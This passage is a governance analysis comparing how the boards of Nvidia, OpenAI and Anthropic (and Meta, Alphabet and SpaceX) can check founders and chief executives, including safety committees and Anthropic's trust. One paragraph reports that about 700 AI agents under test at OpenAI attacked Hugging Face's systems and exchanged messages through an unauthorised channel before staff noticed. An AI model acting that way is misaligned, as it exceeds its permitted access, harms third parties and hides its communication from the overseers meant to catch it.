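The directors changed their minds five days later. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* reports that shareholders and thousands of employees had called for Huang's return, but that President Trump made it possible. Tangermann's *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump joined a board meeting by telephone that weekend to argue for Huang. Trump later called the intervention "very important", according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was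 no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026). Nvidia needs government licences to sell some of its chips abroad, so its directors had more reason to listen to Trump than to any investor.

Nvidia gave different reasons. It said the directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and that "input" from senior officials had convinced them his return posed no national security risk. Consulting the government about that risk was reasonable, because officials had intelligence the board lacked. Trump said the directors had asked for an assurance and received one. But they reinstated Huang before their own investigation had finished.

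Critics have pointed to the directors' long service. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, report that three of the ten directors, including Jones, joined the board in 1993, when Nvidia was founded, and a fourth joined in 1997. The lead independent director, Stephen Neal, is chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm, and had advised the company on governance. The other five had fewer direct links to Nvidia.

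These ties cannot easily explain the reversal. The same ten directors voted unanimously to accept Huang's resignation and, less than two weeks later, to reinstate him. The six who had joined since 2013 were a majority and could have kept him out. The difference between the two votes was the pressure from investors, employees and the president, together with whatever the government told the board.

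The directors kept some of the changes they had made. Jones remained chair, so Huang returned to a board with an independent leader for the first time. The security committee consists entirely of independent directors, and Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to the board's nominating committee. These arrangements have only just begun, but they may give directors earlier warning of problems.

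On 3 December senators questioned Huang harshly about chips diverted to China and discussed subpoenaing the directors, according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026). Some investors and governance experts thought he would struggle to stay in office after that testimony. The directors overseeing the board's continuing investigation have already voted to reinstate him.

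## OpenAI's board from the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman to 2026

In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to his return within five days, three years before Nvidia's directors took back Jensen Huang. OpenAI's directors had two advantages over Nvidia's: no shareholder could vote them out, and most of them had no direct financial interest in the business.

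### The board in November 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' profits. The nonprofit's board kept full control of the subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023, but it had no board seat and no vote on who became a director.

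The directors chose new directors and could remove each other. Three of the nine left during 2023, and the other six could not agree on replacements. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They held no equity, and Altman had only a small indirect interest through an investment fund.

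The vacancies mattered because four votes were a majority of six directors but would not have been a majority of nine.

### Five days in November

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The four directors dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned. |
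| 18–19 November | Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. Talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. |
| 20 November | Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI research team. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. |
| 21 November | The board agreed to Altman's return. |
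| 29 November | Altman formally resumed his post, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. |

The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors gave no examples. Altman testified in 2026 that they had told him little more than that, and he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" (Quartz 2026).

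In their letter, employees demanded that the remaining directors resign and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go through if staff left en masse.

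Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. In the talks, the departing directors got Altman and Brockman to give up their board seats and Altman to accept an outside investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

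### What the directors said under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman and the company, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission. The trial in spring 2026 produced the fullest account of the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that she described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than one decisive act. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

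McCauley's concerns about Altman included complaints from senior managers, resistance to oversight and lying. She said in her deposition that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman allegedly misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

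Murati supported part of this account. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had also provided much of the material in a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the outside directors. The directors therefore relied heavily on two executives, who both soon signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

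The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. The firm concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety, had caused the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

This finding is narrow because the directors had few independent sources of information about OpenAI's products. If they could not believe the chief executive, they could not judge whether the products were safe. McCauley testified that she doubted the board was meaningfully overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

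### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors' legal power to dismiss Altman worked as intended. Four directors removed him in an afternoon, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor could overrule them. But they could not make employees stay under a new chief executive or stop Microsoft from hiring him.

One explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they acted hastily, did not warn important partners, and did not make a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It also found that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. They gave the staff no evidence and had not secured a successor who would stand by the decision. Murati, the successor they chose, was soon trying to bring Altman back. According to Fortune (2026), Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied that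 they were "very bad".

The directors could have prepared better by consulting Microsoft or more of the executives, but that might have alerted Altman. Toner said in 2024 that they kept their plan secret because they expected him to do everything possible to undermine them if he found out. So they had to choose between surprising the people whose support they needed and giving Altman time to win those people over.

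The other explanation is that OpenAI depended too much on its staff and investors for any dismissal to survive their opposition. Microsoft supplied its computing power, had rights to its technology and could hire its researchers. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept control of an organisation that could no longer do its work. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the structures of several AI companies and argues that the cost of developing AI leads all of them to resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests.

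Some employees signed the letter for reasons other than money or loyalty to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Microsoft's offer gave even employees who shared the directors' worries a reason to want Altman back. He therefore had less personal support than the 700 signatures suggest, though the count is an accurate measure of the pressure on the board.

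Nvidia's directors followed a more careful procedure and still took Huang back within two weeks. This suggests that better procedure would not have been enough for OpenAI's board, although President Trump's intervention at Nvidia makes the comparison imperfect. Poor communication probably explains why OpenAI's staff turned against the board so quickly and almost unanimously. The company's dependence on those employees and on Microsoft better explains why the directors then had to give in.

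### The restructuring of October 2025

The dismissal and Altman's return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept a stake and given grants, but it would have lost control of the business. OpenAI's board was therefore preparing to give up the power that the earlier board had used to dismiss Altman.

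The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected. Delaware's attorney general acts for a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and both attorneys general accepted a revised plan that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company's equity, a stake then worth around $130 billion.

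Its control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. The table combines the terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with details from the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the first plan.

| Decision | Who has the power |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation's board alone |
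| Removing them | The Foundation's board, or two-thirds of the shareholders' votes |
| Safety and security matters | The company's directors, who may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits |
| Halting a model's release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits |
| Changing the mission or selling the company | Needs the Foundation's written approval |

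Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the company's directors in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. Removal requires two-thirds of the votes. If votes match equity and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining votes, so they are unlikely to use this power unless nearly all of them agree.

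The safety committee dates from 2024. Altman was originally a member but left that September, when the committee became an independent body with the power to delay releases, according to The Verge. Under the agreements with the two states, the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all board meetings and see the information directors receive. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

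California also required a majority of the company's directors to be independent, and its audit, pay and nominating committees to consist only of independent directors. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. Its executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available to do so twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission. California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco.

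These outside obligations are unusually specific for a self-perpetuating board. But the Foundation has less power than the old nonprofit, whose board could direct any part of the business until 2025. The Foundation's direct power is now mostly limited to safety and security. On other matters, it has to rely on its approval rights and its power to choose the company's directors.

The boundaries of "safety and security" are also unclear. The committee's powers depend partly on a board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company, and OpenAI has published neither. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour speed over caution.

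### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. When the Foundation chooses the company's directors, those nine are in effect choosing themselves. They would also have to vote to remove themselves if the company neglected its mission.

For most of the first year, Kolter was the only exception. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who serves only on its board and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He also joined the safety committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing AI models.

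California had given OpenAI until late October to appoint a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year after the restructuring, acknowledges that Christiano's appointment met this condition but calls the overlap between the Foundation's and the company's boards "a structural conflict of interest". Directors who sit on both boards owe loyalty to the mission at the Foundation, but at the company they have strong reasons to seek higher returns for investors.

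The same review lists directors' outside interests. Altman and D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that works with OpenAI. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI were together worth more than $2 billion. These interests do not show that any contract was unfair, or that the directors concerned voted on it, but whether those directors count as independent depends on the definition. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so every other director is independent if employment is the test. The board itself decides whether any other tie could compromise a director's judgement.

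OpenAI has not responded in detail to the charge of a built-in conflict. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the Foundation wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and credited the two attorneys general with improving the structure. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, though the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

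At the trial, David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value to investors in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer defended the results by pointing out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asking what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more. Neither argument addresses the main problem, which is whether the directors would accept a large loss for the company to avoid a danger to the public.

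The one real benefit of the overlap may be better-informed directors. The directors of 2023 complained that they did not know what was happening inside OpenAI, and people who also serve on the company's board should know more. But Kolter and Christiano get much of the same information as observers, without the second set of duties, so it is hard to see why nine directors need both roles.

### Delays since 2023

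The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring was announced, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but it failed.

Kolter gave better evidence of control in May 2026, when he testified under oath that the safety committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that he also said nobody had pushed back. He did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

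Management first decides whether to release a model, so the committee normally has to step in to stop a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of employees assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. The framework required the company to wait for suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and introduced security controls that add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. There is no public evidence that the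 safety committee ordered these measures. By mid-November OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The board's oversight faced a more serious test shortly before the slowdown, in July, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several earlier warnings. Agents had begun exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel in May. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

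It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about those warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. Its power to halt releases is of little use against this kind of failure, because the agents did the damage during testing, before any release. The committee's wider right to review safety practices covers testing, but it can use that right only if somebody tells it what is going wrong.

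### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). A month later Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

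A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. That control comes from the Class N shares, so the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still appoint the board, as Bracy and a co-author point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). They want the SEC to make OpenAI explain this risk to investors. The Foundation's voting power would probably make OpenAI a controlled company under exchange rules, but the agreement with California would still require an independent majority and independent committees.

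Public investors would have less power than at most listed companies because they could not elect any directors. They could still put pressure on the board by selling their shares, which would also lower the value of employees' shares. The Foundation's directors could also decide to give up the Class N shares. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice of any resulting change of control, but the Foundation's board would make the decision, and nine of its 11 members are also directors of the company.

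## Anthropic's trust-elected directors and founder voting control

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and do not sit on its board, whereas at OpenAI most of the people who choose the directors are also directors. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it gave seven founders a majority of the general shareholder vote, but that majority does not let them elect most of the board.

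Like OpenAI's business today, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, gives its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must also consider the people the company affects. These duties let directors put safety ahead of profit, but directors have little incentive to do so because normally only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic said it created the trust in 2023 for this reason.

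### Five classes of shares

The table combines the S-1 with details from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A shares | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
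| F | A company owned by seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders need very little equity to keep control. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, so the seven together own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. If they all did so, they would own about 2% and still cast at least 50.1% of the general vote. With ten-vote shares, a founder would need to own more than 9% of the company to hold a majority of the votes. Issuing new shares does not dilute the founders' votes.

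Anthropic differs from SpaceX because no single founder controls its Class F share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, share control with Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. If the seven founders cannot agree by majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Investors may not know who will next have a say, because the founders can name confidential, ranked successors (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

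### Four seats and three seats

The trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board and the general vote elects three, according to Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*, which draws on the final prospectus. One of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

In the listing, investors lost the one board seat they had filled themselves. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October. Holders of common shares had elected the two Amodeis, and holders of preferred shares, which investors had bought in earlier funding rounds, had elected Yasmin Razavi. Anthropic had created a seat for investors in 2023 so that the board would hear their views directly. The founders now decide all three general seats unless they deadlock.

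The trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Controlled companies are exempt from having a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on the committee. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. A separate safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected all three outside directors.

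### How trustees are chosen and what they are told

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the other trustees can renew without limit. According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service.

The founders have no vote on new trustees, but they have a chance to influence the choice. The trustees must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment, so Daniela Amodei will hear of it beforehand. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees must also consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Consultation is much weaker than a veto, but over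 several years, trustees who want good relations with the company could come to avoid candidates its leaders dislike.

The trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may sometimes refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also give the trustees advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. These rights are broader than most shareholders', but apart from the notices, trustees have to know what to ask for. Enron's audit committee, for example, never demanded the forms that would have exposed the LJM deals, although it could have.

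Trustees also cannot tell the company how to act on what they learn. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the S-1, they have no authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise the board and the executives, but if the advice is ignored, their remaining power is to change the directors.

### Who can override the trust

When the trust began, its designers expected some of its rules to need correction, so they provided three ways to change its powers:

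- the trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change;
- the trustees and the board could agree on one, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors;
- a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The third route alarmed critics. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the trust might have little independence if shareholders could rewrite its rules, and that outsiders could not judge the risk because Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had announced that the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, without giving percentages. An update to the post quotes a partial answer from Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, who said that Amazon and Google could not elect directors and that their shares would not count towards the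 supermajority. This ruled out the two most obvious threats but did not show who held the shares that would count.

An earlier version of the charter partly answered that question. In the trust's first years, one way to change its powers required separate majorities of several groups of shares, including the founders' voting shares and the earliest investors' shares. The founders' consent therefore mattered long before they had a special share. By October 2026, the charter allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. loops inferred that any way of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

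The listing gave employees a say in whether the founders can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, that the founders can do so if employees join them. Employees would probably act through the Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters. Founders cannot vote as Class E holders, so the employees' consent is a separate check on them.

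This protection depends on whether employees would ever oppose the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with Sam Altman against the directors. Employees who believe in their leaders, and whose own shares would lose value in a long dispute, are unlikely to defend trustees they have never met. A formal vote could still be better than the letter OpenAI's employees signed, because it would take longer and the trustees could use that time to explain themselves.

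It is harder for the trustees to override the founders. The trustees cannot cancel the founders' Class F share or remove the directors elected in the general vote. Their four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, since that normally takes only a board majority, but he would keep a say over the Class F share and could keep a board seat.

The company can also enforce the trust agreement in court, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not mention a similar right for the public. California's attorney general, by contrast, can take OpenAI to court over its restructuring agreement.

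### A dispute over a new model

Suppose tests suggest that a new Claude model could help criminals attack power grids. The four directors elected by the trust want to delay its release for three months to add safeguards. The founders think the existing safeguards are good enough and that rivals will release similar models anyway.

If all seven seats are filled, the four trust-elected directors outvote the other three. The founders' 50.1% of the shareholder vote does not matter at this stage, because the board and managers, not shareholders, decide whether to release a model. The founders could replace the three directors they elect without changing the result, and they cannot remove the other four. The law also protects the four against claims that they neglected shareholders, because directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the danger to outsiders against lost sales.

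The majority is thin, however. The model is released if one of the four agrees with the founders, and the vote is tied at three to three if one of the four seats is empty. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, whom the directors were trying to restrain, would then have broken the tie.

The directors also need to know about the tests before the release. Managers might decide that the results are routine and leave them off the agenda, which Daniela Amodei oversees if she has a chair's usual powers. The safety and risk committee could prevent this if it receives test results automatically. The trustees might hear of the problem last, because an ordinary model release may not count as an action that requires advance notice.

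Three months without the new model would be expensive and might lose Anthropic customers, but it would not bankrupt the company. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from the end of September, or almost $6 billion a month, according to Zinner. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale alongside it.

If the founders refused to accept the result, they could ask employees to vote with them to change the trust's powers. They could also threaten to resign, which might work better. The four directors would then face the same dilemma that Tesla's directors faced over Musk's pay.

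If the trustees wanted to delay a release but the directors they elected did not, the trustees would have to replace some of those directors with people who would vote differently. The release could happen before they found suitable people, and good candidates might refuse to join a board that had just lost members for exercising their own judgement. OpenAI's safety committee has a more direct power, because it can halt a release itself.

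### Slow appointments and high turnover

The trust first had the right to elect one of five directors. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would be able to elect a majority within four years. A fundraising milestone brought that date forward, apparently to November 2024. Trust-appointed directors did not become a majority until April 2026, when Narasimhan joined Hastings, Liddell and Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. Anthropic announced the majority at the time. The trust therefore left some of its power unused for about 17 months.

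The trust's directors had lost their majority by early October 2026. Kreps was no longer on the board and the seat was vacant, so they held three of the six filled seats. The trust also had a vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic had also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but he was no longer a trustee by October 2026. The other trustees that month were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman,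 who had joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month.

A drawback of high turnover is that two of the four trustees had served for less than six months when the company went public. But the turnover also suggests that Anthropic's founders have not filled the trust with old friends who stay for decades, as Nvidia's longest-serving directors have.

There is no public record of the trust removing a director, or of its directors stopping or changing anything the founders wanted. This is weak evidence either way, because a disagreement settled in private would not appear in the public record. But OpenAI's safety committee is known to have asked for delays, and there is no record of Anthropic's trust doing anything comparable.

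### Arguments for and against the design

The main argument for the trust is that it separates choosing directors from running the company. Bebchuk and Hamdani's main objection to ordinary independent directors is that the controlling shareholder decides whether they keep their seats. Anthropic's founders do not have that power over most directors. The trustees, who gain nothing from a higher share price, can reappoint directors who oppose the founders. The founders still manage the company day to day and can block shareholder proposals, so the trustees do not need to know how to run an AI company.

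The trust's power to elect directors and the founders' voting control also reinforce each other against investors. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have no general vote, and public shareholders cannot replace the trust's directors or outvote a united group of founders. If Anthropic's leaders want to give up profit for safety, shareholders will find it very hard to stop them. Suppliers keep some leverage through their contracts, which set the conditions for financing and the consequences of unpaid rent, although Zinner notes that having this leverage does not show they have used it.

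The design is a weaker check if the founders are the ones taking the risk. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts, and the trust, whose share has no end date, to take over once enough of them have left. The board will then also split into three groups with three-year terms, which will make it slower for anyone else to win control of the general seats.

Mowshowitz also calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' careers support this. They know about global health, national security, central banking and physics, but none is known mainly for AI safety research, as Christiano was. Trustees choose directors and do not assess models, so judging character may matter more than technical knowledge. But they also need to recognise which directors understand the dangers of AI, and neither member of the board's safety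 and risk committee comes from AI research.

Legal scholars have doubts about the wider idea. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's structure may be well equipped to ensure safety. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard on "mission guardians", bodies inside a for-profit company that can override its investors. By Fortune's count, only three companies have ever had them, including Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's came into open conflict with its parent, Unilever, and OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI the guardians faced an owner or a chief executive with far more practical power. Anthropic's trustees would face seven founders who also have most of the general votes.

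In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the arrangement to others. The trust has since gained the right to elect most of the board, but it is not known to have used that right in a dispute with the founders.

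## What added independent seats could do at AI companies

A body other than the ordinary shareholders chooses most or all of the directors at Anthropic and OpenAI, while the founders' votes decide who becomes a director at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet. All five companies already have several independent directors, so the value of adding two more depends mainly on who would choose them and what they could block.

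| Company | Most votes | Who elects directors | Who can remove them | Independent directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, on the choice of directors | The Foundation | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders' votes | All except Sam Altman, if employment is the test |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% of the general vote | The trust fills four seats, the general vote three | The trust for its four, the general vote for the rest | Three outside directors, all chosen by the trust |
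| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, 82.4% | Musk, through two separate votes | Musk | 6 of 9 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | 11 of 12 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52.7% together | Page and Brin, if they agree | Page and Brin, if they agree | 7 of 10 |

Meta's figures come from its *Proxy Statement* (2026), and Alphabet's come from its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

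### Meta and Alphabet

Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta's shares, and nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each. As a controlled company, Meta does not need an independent majority on its board, but every director except Zuckerberg counts as independent. The lead independent director can put items on the agenda and call special meetings. But Zuckerberg could vote out all eleven independent directors at the next annual meeting.

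Some directors whom Meta's board counts as independent also do business with the company. Patrick Collison runs Stripe and Andrew Houston runs Dropbox, and Meta pays both companies for services. Until May 2026 the board also counted Hock Tan as independent, although Meta paid Broadcom, the chipmaker he runs, about $2.3 billion in 2025. Another director, Dina Powell McCormick, left the board in December 2025 and joined Meta's management.

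Meta shareholders other than Zuckerberg are less satisfied than the company's election results suggest. In May 2026 a proposal to change the dual-class structure won 26.5% of all votes, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as the board recommended, at least two-thirds of the other votes must have supported it. Without his votes, support for Peggy Alford, who chairs the nominating committee, would have been only 56.3%.

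At Alphabet, neither Page nor Brin alone has a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could decide an election if the two disagreed. The chair is independent, but three of the seven independent directors, including the chair, joined the board more than twenty years ago. In 2026 shareholders voted on a proposal about the board's oversight of AI (Boardroom Alpha, 2026). The board opposed it, and it failed.

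### Seats the founder can empty

Suppose a founder holds 60% of the shareholder votes at a company with seven directors. The board adds two independent directors, who oppose releasing a risky model. Stopping the release now takes five board votes instead of four, so the new directors need three of the original seven to join them. Four of the original directors could already have stopped it on the old board, so the new seats change the result only if exactly three of the original directors object. In that case, a 4–3 approval becomes a 5–4 refusal.

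If the founder fills the new seats, the founder may be able to reverse that refusal within a day. A majority holder can normally remove directors without giving a reason, and Delaware law lets shareholders act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. The founder could sign a written consent removing the two newcomers, and the remaining seven directors could then approve the release 4–3. Alternatively, the founder could enlarge the board and add two allies, making the vote 6–5 for approval.

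Moving the company to another state takes longer, because a Delaware board must approve the move before shareholders vote. But the founder can replace the board first. The two directors can ask questions and record objections only as long as the founder keeps them on the board.

Independent directors already hold 92% of the seats on Meta's board. Adding two more would raise their share to only 93%, and Zuckerberg would have the same power over the new directors as he has over the current ones.

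### Seats an outside body protects

If a trust, a university or a regulator appoints the two added directors and only that body can remove them, the founder could still replace the three original directors who objected. That would turn the 5–4 refusal into a 7–2 approval. The founder could also enlarge the board, or have it delegate sensitive decisions to a committee that includes neither protected director.

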